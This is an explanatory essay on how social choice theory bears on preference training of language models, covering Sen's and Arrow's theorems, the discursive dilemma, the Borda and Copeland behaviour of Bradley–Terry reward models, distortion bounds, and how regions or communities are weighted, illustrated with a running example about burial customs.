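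The same thing can happen with communities. Suppose a developer can add only one frank guide to contraception, written for either a strict community or a secular one. The strict community wants no guide at all, but would rather the guide went to its own teenagers, whose elders can correct them, than to the secular community's teenagers. The secular community thinks the strict community's teenagers need the guide most, but would rather give it to its own teenagers than have no guide. If each community has the final say over its own teenagers, the secular teenagers get the guide, even though both communities would rather the strict community's teenagers got it.

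That isn't a good reason to overrule either community. The conflict arises only because each cares what other people's children read, and a developer can give such preferences no weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen himself argued that a requirement to defer to unanimous preferences may be too demanding on moral grounds. A developer can therefore give communities the final say over their own affairs, as long as it accepts that they will sometimes all prefer a different outcome.

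Letting the communities bargain for the outcome they both prefer is more troubling than letting Prude and Lewd do so. Prude would be agreeing to read the book himself, while the strict community's leaders would be making a deal about what its teenagers read. Sen's theorem is about individuals, and a community has a single preference only after somebody has combined its members' views, often at the expense of its minorities.

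### Voting on principles one at a time

Another difficulty is that a constitution's principles must be consistent with each other. List and Pettit (2002) explain this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a case from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

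| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it could also arise when three people judge a chatbot's output. Majority votes could find the output safe and helpful but reject it, even though all three people agree that the chatbot should give safe and helpful outputs.

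List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any coherent set of judgments from each person, treat all people alike, and treat all statements alike, so that two statements with the same supporters get the same verdict. No such rule can guarantee collective judgments that take a side on every statement, avoid contradictions, and include everything that follows from them. The proof requires only two people, two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

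Imagine that Communities A, B and C each cast one vote on three lines of a constitution:

| Community | The model should respect mourning customs | Respecting a custom rules out advice on avoiding it | The model should give no advice on avoiding mourning customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The winning positions contradict one another. Under them, the model must respect mourning customs, and respect means withholding a certain kind of advice, but the model may also give that advice. The vote therefore doesn't settle what the model should tell a widow who asks how to get out of her months of seclusion.

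In practice, the model that judges answers against the constitution implicitly decides which principles take precedence and how to trade them off, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) observes. The paper proposes applying the same principles in several ways, such as by a majority vote among them, and measuring how often the verdicts differ. Frequent disagreement would mean that the written text leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it.

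The theorem applies only to principles that are logically connected. Someone asked about a bad haircut may find it hard to be both honest and kind, but "be honest" and "be kind" do not logically contradict each other. Drafters can also avoid formal contradictions by writing vaguely, though this leaves the judge to resolve the disagreement.

Several methods restore consistency, but each has a drawback. A group can, for example, vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one, and the group accepts a sacrifice that every worker opposes.

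Alternatively, a group can require larger majorities. For k statements, contradictions become impossible if each one needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, which is more than 95% for 20 principles. If everyone in Communities A, B and C had a vote, C's 10% could then block any principle that would impose on it. But A and B could also block every principle that C needs. The constitution would impose less, but it would also leave more out, and the model's existing tendencies would determine its behavior in the cases left out.

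### Is universal alignment impossible?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF. It concludes that democratic norms do not single out one voting rule for training a model, and that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private ethical preferences. Mishra therefore calls universal alignment by RLHF impossible, and recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

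The case for disclosure is sound. If three rules that treat voters equally can pick three different winners, people outside the company need to know which rule it used.

The argument from Sen is weaker, and Mishra's own example doesn't produce a paradox. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets the second annotator decide both between "complicated" and "fascist" and between "not fascist" and "complicated". The result is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist", which is the second annotator's own ranking. It also respects the only preference the annotators share, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's paradox requires at least two people with a final say. Even if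 the first annotator decided between "complicated" and "fascist", a cycle would arise only if the second preferred "fascist" to "not fascist", the opposite of the view Mishra describes.

Sen's theorem applies only when some choices are private to someone, and what a chatbot tells the public about a political party isn't private to any annotator.

Both theorems also depend on assumptions that a developer may be able to drop. Arrow allowed only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowing the strength of each person's preferences is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between people. If they can, adding them up is a natural rule. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recounts a theorem by Harsanyi that makes addition the only acceptable rule, under certain assumptions about rational choice and equal treatment. Suppose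 each member of C, which is 10% of the population, would lose ten units if the sentence about urgent burials were left out, and everyone else would lose one unit by reading it. Averaged over the whole population, the loss would be 1.0 unit per person without the sentence and 0.9 with it, so the sentence would stay in.

People may not report their ratings honestly. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who would rate an answer 3 out of 10 while two others rate it 6. By reporting 0, this person pulls the average down from 5 to 4. Using the median, or middle rating, prevents this because it stays at 6 either way. But the median also ignores how much a small minority has at stake, because a tenth of the voters can rarely move it far. Verbal grades such as "good" and "poor" can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions, but only if people mean roughly the same thing by them, which is doubtful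 across cultures.

Cycles can also disappear because people's preferences share a structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied options that lie along a single line, such as cold, warm and hot porridge, where each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favorite at the top. The burial answers could lie on such a line in the order M, N, L, from least to most urgent. But if everyone in A favors M, the middle voter belongs to A, because A is 55% of the population. M then wins without a paradox, and C gets the answer it likes least.

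Lotteries are another response to cycles. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a model should choose among answers with set probabilities. But the preference-training method that Liu and colleagues analyze uses a lottery only when no single answer beats all the others. With A united behind M, that method would give C nothing.

The most important assumption to question is that everyone must get the same answer. If a grieving man tells the chatbot his faith, it can give him an answer conditional on that faith without changing what anyone else receives. Mishra accepts that answers can differ and calls for models built for particular groups. Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate systems to a dinner party splitting up to eat at different restaurants. They also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with each other, and that a national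 government may need one system for everybody.

Once developers can use these options, Mishra's impossibility claim mostly reduces to the claim that any model will disappoint each user in some respect. That is probably true, but it follows from ordinary disagreement, so we don't need a theorem to show it.

### Using social choice anyway

Conitzer and colleagues, 12 researchers in fields including computer science and philosophy, think the theorems are a reason to use social choice theory more. RLHF already combines conflicting judgments, in a way they call "rather intransparent or flawed", and declining to choose a rule leaves that method in place. They expect that consulting a wider range of people through an explicit process would be fairer, catch problems that a narrower group would miss, and win more public acceptance.

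One of their proposals adds a step to preference training in which a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, a published rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, then simulate a representative sample of the population and combine the predicted ratings. If the votes contradict one another, the rule can choose the consistent set of judgments closest to what people said.

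The paper proposes these methods but doesn't report any experiments on them. The simulated sample seems riskier for small groups. If few members of C took part, the system may fill C's seats with guesses based on everyone else. An explicit rule could also hurt C, since a developer could openly choose simple majority voting.

Still, the choice of method matters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies of undesirable properties in RLHF-trained models, including giving minority groups too little weight. It links these problems to the fact that RLHF never directly addresses how to combine conflicting preferences. If the rule for combining them were published, members of C could work out how it treated them and argue for a different one.

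## What voting rule does ordinary preference training apply?

Under ideal conditions, preference training ranks answers by their Borda score, but a routine step in preparing the data can replace this voting rule with one that picks a different winner. The mathematics of preference training largely determines how it combines annotators' judgments, so outsiders who know the method can work out how it treats a group like C.

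### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Developers have the choices and need the scores, so they work backward. For each comparison they calculate a penalty, called the loss:

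loss = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The loss is 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

The formula does not record who made each choice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a reward model for a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. If 55% of people choose M over N, the formula represents everyone as one person who chooses M 55% of the time, even if the population is really two communities that each always make the same choice.

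### Why the scores follow Borda

In the burial example, suppose that everyone in A (55% of people) ranks the answers M, N, L, everyone in B (35%) ranks them N, L, M, and everyone in C (10%) ranks them L, N, M. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons from these people gives L a score of 0, M about 0.80 and N about 1.16, so N, the neutral answer, wins.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted model's prediction |
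|---|---|---|
| M over N | 55% | 41% |
| M over L | 55% | 69% |
| N over L | 90% | 76% |

The fitted model gets all three comparisons wrong, but it gets each answer's average win rate right. N actually beats M 45% of the time and L 90% of the time, an average of 67.5%. The model predicts 59% and 76%, which also average 67.5%, so it wrongly predicts that most people prefer N to M.

That average is N's Borda score, 0.675. M's score is 0.55, because M beats each of the other answers 55% of the time. L's score is 0.275. The points-based Borda count puts the answers in the same order.

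Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this match is general. Raising an answer's reward slightly lowers the loss on comparisons that answer won and increases it on those it lost. At the minimum, these effects cancel, which happens only when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average against the same set of answers, the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

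The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that pairs are drawn independently from one pool of answers, and that training can set each answer's score without affecting the others. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must score answers that nobody has judged.

Even in the ideal case, the result depends on which answers are in the pool. Without L, M would beat N by 55% to 45%. L, the answer C prefers, comes last, but including it stops the model from imposing A's custom on everyone. The study of five countries found that models rarely draft traditional answers. If the same is true of answers like L, C may lose even this indirect protection.

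### When developers take majority votes first

Many prominent systems turn people's comparisons into majority labels before fitting the reward model. In the example, every comparison between M and N would then carry the label "M is better", and the judgments of the 45% who disagreed would disappear from the data. M and N would each beat L.

The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win. M wins two contests, N wins one and L wins none, so M becomes the default.

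| Rule | M | N | L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.275 | N |
| Copeland wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | M |

C suffers one of the two kinds of loss under either rule. Borda leads to the neutral answer, which omits what C's families need to know, while Copeland leads to an answer that imposes A's custom on them. An engineer could choose between the rules while cleaning the data, just by treating disagreement as noise.

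Supporters of majority rule can fairly object to N's victory, since 55% of people prefer M to N. But majority labels also omit the size of each majority. M's 55% majority over N and N's 90% majority over L both become certainties, so the reward model cannot distinguish a divided population from one that nearly agrees.

### What happens to a distinctive answer

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability more than strong support. An answer does well if most people find it tolerable compared with the alternatives, and badly if one group loves it and everyone else ranks it last. Critics have long complained that this favors bland options. In the burial example, Borda favors "customs vary" over an answer that explains how to arrange a burial by tomorrow.

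L's score depends mostly on people outside C. If C doubled to 20% of the population, with A at 50% and B at 30%, L's score would rise only from 0.275 to 0.35. If C stayed the same size but everyone in A ranked L second instead of last, L's score would double to 0.55. C's members would therefore gain more by persuading A that L is tolerable than by recruiting more annotators.

Borda favors inoffensive answers, which can protect minorities from imposition. But with C fixed at 10%, M wins under Borda too once A exceeds about 63% of the population.

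A can also win by misreporting its preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is well known under Borda. If half of A's members pretend to prefer L whenever they have to choose between N and L, N's score falls to about 0.54 and M wins with 0.55. These false votes for C's answer, L, defeat the compromise, N, and C gets M, the answer it likes least.

### How training enlarges a majority

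Once the reward model has scored the answers, further training determines how often the language model gives each one. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × r),

where s is the optimization strength, meaning how hard training pushes toward high scores. It is the inverse of the penalty β discussed earlier, so a smaller penalty means greater strength.

With only two answers, this reduces to the earlier formula for the odds. If 60% of people prefer one answer and the model initially gives each answer half the time, the results are:

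| Optimization strength | Answer preferred by 60% | Answer preferred by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The usual settings that Slocum and colleagues report correspond to strengths of 10 to 100, so the last row is at the low end of normal practice. The same formula describes the ideal result of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

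If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three burial answers, a strength of 1 would make the trained model give N about 50% of the time, M 35% and L 16%. At a strength of 10, it would give N 97% of the time and L roughly once in 100,000 conversations. If training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model would give only the answer with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out.

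Gentler training doesn't necessarily represent people more fairly, because the result also depends on the old probability in the formula. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting model's bias carries over to the trained model even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer that the starting model gives only 1% of the time. At a training strength of 1, the trained model would give it only 1.5% of the time. At 10 it would give it 37% of the time, and at 20 about 97%.

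Weak training thus preserves the patterns of web text, while strong training exaggerates the majority preference among annotators. A custom that is rare in both sources will be rare in the model's answers either way. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model virtually ignores minority preferences.

They also compared pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly. This shows that a starting model can strongly favor one answer, but it doesn't measure bias against any group's views. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer answer is usually much less probable than a short one.

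### Missing information about the annotator

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. A person's religion, income or interpretation of the instructions can be hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Preference training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but a few lose information they need to pay for college.

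Training on pairwise comparisons would also remove the sentence about urgent burials, because the other 90% choose the version without it and the data don't record how large C's loss is. Adding up everyone's losses kept the sentence when the losses of C's members counted ten times as much as other people's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings, so someone's favorite answer counts the same whether it matters to them a lot or a little. They also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using only preference comparisons, even with unlimited data.

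If people's individual differences affect every answer in the same random way, Borda usually ranks the answers in the same order as average benefit. The two rankings are more likely to differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as one would expect with local customs. Giving strong feelings more weight would not always help, because the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

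Developers can at least look for signs of hidden context. The researchers trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Some annotators had judged the answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone.

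An ordinary reward model trained on both standards scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. A developer could infer from a wide range of scores that communities disagree about a burial answer, but not which communities disagree or what each one needs.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose a model drafts seven paraphrases of M but only one version each of N and L, and people are evenly split between any two paraphrases. Each version of M then has a Borda score of 0.513 and N has 0.506, so A's custom wins even though nobody has changed their mind.

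N wins the original contest because it does well against L. That success counts for less when most of the alternatives are versions of M. A starting model that has learned A's custom best could therefore skew the vote just by repeating it.

Exact copies are easy to delete, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores when answers are weighted this way.

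Someone still has to decide which answers count as close. "Hold the funeral by tomorrow" and "hold the funeral by Friday" differ by one word, and a general measure of textual similarity might treat them as the same advice, even though only one is acceptable to C's families.

### When everyone agrees and still loses

If everyone prefers one answer to another, any sensible voting rule should rank the preferred answer higher. Borda does, but a reward model may not. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a fixed weighted sum of its features. It proves that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or many similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

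In a crude example, a reward model can consider only the length of an answer. Everyone prefers a 60-word answer to a 50-word one because the extra words include a useful phone number. Everyone also prefers both to a rambling answer of 500 words. The model must either reward length or penalize it, and penalizing it fits the two comparisons where the lengths differ most. It then ranks the 50-word answer above the 60-word one, although everyone prefers the reverse.

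Modern reward models use thousands of features but still score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues explain that an answer everyone prefers can lose if it depends on features that matter little to the overall fit. This seems a particular risk for rare questions. If almost all the training data rewards brief, comforting replies to grieving users, the model may penalize a detailed list of burial arrangements even when everyone who judged that list preferred it.

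Later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows the same failure in richer kinds of reward model. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they also found that changing the weight given to each comparison can restore respect for both unanimous and majority preferences. These proofs don't establish how often real reward models reverse a unanimous choice.

### How much benefit can be lost?

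Gölz and colleagues measure how much is lost by knowing only people's choices. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. People choose between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their values multiplied by a constant, η, which sets how reliably they pick the answer they value more. If η is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, they pick the answer they value more 62% of the time.

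The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could have delivered to the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the benefit they could have had.

Their proof that some distortion is unavoidable uses a small minority with a strong need. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With η at 5, comparisons between the minority's answer and any other split almost exactly 50–50. But the minority's answer has an average value of 0.20, and each of the others averages 0.08. A developer who sees only even splits cannot tell which answer has the highest average value.

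With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. Nash learning, an alternative to reward models, achieves this limit. For Borda, the proven ceiling is the square of the same expression, or about 6.4.

The guarantee for ordinary preference training gets much worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point, because worst-case distortion then grows at least exponentially with η. In the example behind this result, nearly everyone wants an answer that the starting model almost never gives, so training can realistically choose only between two others. The majority values one slightly, and only a tiny minority values the other. Annotators mostly compared each of these with the popular answer, and the minority's favorite beat the popular answer slightly more often than the other did. The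 trained model therefore gives everyone the minority's favorite, which shows that preference training's errors can favor a minority.

The same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could, in the worst case, be far less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

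Low distortion alone would not protect C, because it concerns the average over everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a guarantee for the whole population does not extend to the groups within it.

### What a second comparison adds

Halpern and colleagues showed that one choice per person is not enough to distinguish indifference from an even split between strong convictions. A second choice from each person can help, because it shows whether the same person's answers are correlated.

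Suppose people choose between two communities' customs, once for burial timing and once for mourning food. In one population, nobody cares and everyone picks at random. In another, half the people always choose the first community's custom and half always choose the second's. Each question splits 50–50 in both populations. But half the people in the indifferent population pick one custom from each community, while nobody in the divided population does.

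Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, if preferences have a suitable structure, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding answers that benefit one group at another's expense. The developer can also learn more by asking people to choose the best of three answers, or by recording how long they take to decide, since response time may indicate how strongly they feel.

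Collecting several comparisons from each person is not enough, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss adds up all the comparisons without linking those from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower limit on distortion still applies to both ordinary preference training and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons. To benefit from a second question, the developer also needs a method that keeps each person's answers together.

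### Tests on real models

Most of these results are theorems about idealized settings. The Borda and Copeland results assume a reward model that can assign any score to each answer, and the formula for optimization strength assumes perfectly completed training. The unanimity and distortion results show how badly preference training can fail but don't measure how badly it usually does.

The most direct test of the Borda theorem is a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which involved no language model. Some simulated answers had the same value for everyone, while the value of others depended on a hidden factor. The learned scores closely followed Borda counts and differed from average value, as the theorem predicts.

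Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, which ignored group membership, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more value. The loss is real but much smaller than the worst cases in the theory. Coffee is also an easy test, since few people consider being served the wrong coffee a moral wrong.

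Experiments on larger models give better evidence that one-sided training narrows a model's behavior. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side of everyday value questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. They trained all three models directly on the desired answers, and also tried preference training on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

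The models increasingly defaulted to the side they were trained to favor, including on topics held out of training. They also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. For both preference training and DPO, stronger optimization made this decline worse for the same number of training steps. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view.

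This matters for C because a user who states their faith may not get a suitable answer from a model that can no longer adopt that perspective. The loss was at least partly reversible. Directly trained versions of Llama had almost entirely lost the ability to follow the other side, but a small amount of training in recognizing both views raised their success rate above 90% and largely preserved the default.

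In the main experiments, the models were told that everyone preferred the same side, whereas commercial training combines many goals and conflicting judgments. The experiments show what strong one-sided pressure can do, but not whether a 55% majority has the same effect in a deployed chatbot. Developers may already have the data to investigate this. If several annotators have judged each pair of answers, a developer can calculate the Borda and Copeland rankings, check which one its reward model matches, and count how often the finished model gives each answer.

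## How much should each region or community count?

A developer that has collected judgments from several regions has to decide how much each region counts. Standard preference training sets these weights implicitly. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it treats annotators as interchangeable draws from one population, so a region that supplies more comparisons has more influence on the reward model.

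These accidental weights vary a lot. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for teaching models the values of different countries, has 18,096 rows from India and 18,157 from Brazil. The paper compares it with a subset of Community Alignment, a dataset built by Zhang and colleagues. The subset includes only prompts that annotators wrote themselves, and it has 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil. Training on PLURAL would give the two countries nearly equal weight, while training on the Community Alignment subset would give India about 1.7 times Brazil's weight, although India has nearly seven times as many people.

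### Four sets of weights

Suppose three regions have populations of 100 million, 25 million and 1 million. In the largest region, 10% of people use the chatbot, compared with 60% in the middle region and 50% in the smallest.

| Region | By population | Equal per region | By users | By square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 79.4% | 33.3% | 39.2% | 62.5% |
| 25 million | 19.8% | 33.3% | 58.8% | 31.25% |
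| 1 million | 0.8% | 33.3% | 2.0% | 6.25% |

Weighting regions by population counts every person equally but leaves the smallest region with almost no say. With three regions, the largest having 100 times as many people as the smallest, equal weights give the smallest region a third of the total, so each of its residents counts as much as 100 people in the largest. Weighting by the square root of population reduces that to ten.

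The argument for weighting communities by their number of users is that users live with the model's answers. But people may avoid a chatbot because it handles their language or customs badly, and user weights would then give the developer even less reason to improve it. The model can also affect people who don't use it, such as residents whose letters a town hall answers with the chatbot.

Under equal or square-root weights, a region can gain influence by splitting up. If the largest region split into four regions of 25 million people each, its people's share of the total weight would rise from a third to two-thirds under equal weights, and from 62.5% to 77% under square-root weights. Under population weights, their share would stay the same.

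Treating the three communities in the burial example as regions shows what reweighting could do for Community C. With population weights, A has 55% of the total, so its own answer, M, becomes the default if the developer takes majority votes first. Square-root weights cut A's share to 45% and raise C's from 10% to 19%. The neutral answer, N, then wins under both the Borda and Copeland rules, as it does with equal weights.

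Reweighting can therefore stop A from imposing its custom, but it does little to prevent omission. L, the answer that explains how to arrange a burial within a day, wins under either rule only if C holds more than half of the total weight, and C would then be imposing its custom on everyone else.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights for councils in which each region's delegation casts all its votes together. A citizen changes such a council's decision only if their vote tips the result in their region and their region's votes tip the result in the council.

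Penrose assumed that people in a region vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) show in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* that one person's chance of deciding the vote in a region of n voters is then about 0.8/√n. That is 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. Each voter in the larger region has a tenth of the chance, so giving that region ten times the power in the council gives voters in both regions equal power.

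Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, reaches the same weights by looking for those that bring the council's result as close as possible to a vote of the whole population. He proves that each region's weight should be proportional to its expected margin, meaning the number of people who agree with their delegate minus the number who disagree. The proof assumes that opinions in different regions are independent.

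| Region | Typical margin if people vote like coin tosses | Margin if the region leans 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8,000 | 10 million |
| 25 million | 4,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 million | 800 | 100,000 |

In the coin-toss column, the largest region's margin is ten times the smallest's, which gives Penrose's weights. But people in the same region share churches, schools and news, so their votes may not be independent. Kirsch's example is a country with a strong Catholic Church, where voters may share a view on abortion but perhaps not on speed limits. If every region leans about 55 to 45 one way or the other, the largest region's margin is 100 times the smallest's, and the best weights are proportional to population.

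Penrose's square-root rule is meant for delegates who vote as a bloc, but it fails when the residents vote as a bloc too. Kirsch also studies voters who imitate one another. Square-root weights remain best while the imitation is weak, but above a threshold, weights proportional to population are best. If shared opinion is weaker in larger regions, the best weights can fall anywhere between square-root and population weights.

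Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. The chance of casting a deciding vote fell roughly in proportion to the number of voters, not its square root. They concluded that population weights are "basically fair" and that square-root weights give people in large regions too little influence.

People in a region tend to lean the same way on burial customs, so Penrose's argument gives little support to square-root weights here. There may be other reasons to give a small region extra weight, for example if it keeps losing and has a lot at stake, but the developer should then defend the extra weight as protection for a minority. Kirsch's standard doesn't justify that protection, because matching the popular vote doesn't help a community that loses the popular vote.

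A region's weight can also differ from its actual power. If each region casts its whole weight as a block and a simple majority wins, the region with 62.5% of the weight decides everything, just as it would with 79.4%. Gelman and colleagues give an example with four regions holding 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three form a majority, so those three have equal power and the fourth has none. A developer can avoid this by using the weights to average scores, so that even a region with 6.25% of the weight has some effect.

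### Voting in two stages

A developer might instead let each region settle its own position and then combine them. Suppose three regions of 100 people each vote on a proposed default.

| Region | For | Against | Regional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | For |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | For |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | Against |
| Total | 112 | 188 | For, by two regions to one |

The default passes with the support of 37% of the people. Kirsch describes a measure of such reversals called the majority deficit, from the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover. It is the number by which the losing majority outnumbers the winners, here 76. Weighting the regions by population would not have prevented this reversal, because they are the same size. With many large regions, an option can win with barely more than a quarter of all votes by taking just over half the votes in just over half the regions.

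The reversal happens because the first stage discards the votes of each region's minority. Regions 1 and 2 contain 98 opponents, but each region reports only "for", so its full weight goes to the side they voted against. A region that split 51 to 49 sends the second stage the same report as a unanimous one, so no choice of weights at that stage can restore the 98 lost votes.

The simplest remedy is for each region to report its split. Averaging 51%, 51% and 10% gives 37%, so the default fails. The developer can still give a small region extra weight without treating it as unanimous.

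A regional percentage still doesn't show who disagreed. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an answer, the overall figure is 50%. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would match that figure while being badly wrong about both. To catch this, a developer needs records of individual answers, along with any background information people were willing to share.

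### Drawing the boundaries

Suppose 120 of the 300 people want the default to advise burial within a day, and the developer can choose how to divide everyone into three regions of 100. The table shows how many supporters live in each region.

| How supporters are distributed | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Regions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mostly in one region | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
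| Split between two regions | 60 | 60 | 0 | 2 |

The supporters are 40% of the population under every set of boundaries, but they win the vote under the last one. The 80 opponents in regions 1 and 2 become internal minorities there, although their side has a majority overall.

AI developers decide whether a "region" is a country, a language or a market, and that choice affects how minorities are represented. Muslims are a minority in every Western European country, so grouping answers by country makes them a minority within each group. Grouping by religion would represent their views separately. Wu and Bodhwani point out that linguistic and religious communities may cross national borders.

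Much of the research on two-stage voting treats the groups of voters as fixed. According to *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*, the groups often exist already, as the member states of the European Union do. An AI developer has less justification for treating them as fixed, because it can regroup the same answers by country, language or religion and check whether the winning answer changes.

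### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to balance regions when recruiting 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 country studies, with quotas meant to recruit a similar number of people from each part of the world. Participants talked to language models about subjects they chose, including some that were controversial where they lived, and rated the opening answers of up to four models at a time, from a pool of 21.

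PRISM's large British and American samples tilt it toward the West, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. *PLURAL* repeats the criticism and adds that PRISM lacks diversity of values. Recruiting only English speakers also seriously limits what a quota can achieve, because twenty people from a country where few speak English may fill its quota without being much like most people there.

Participants' opinions of the models differed by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since rankings from small samples varied a lot. People also disagreed when they asked nearly the same question. In one cluster of conversations about whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not.

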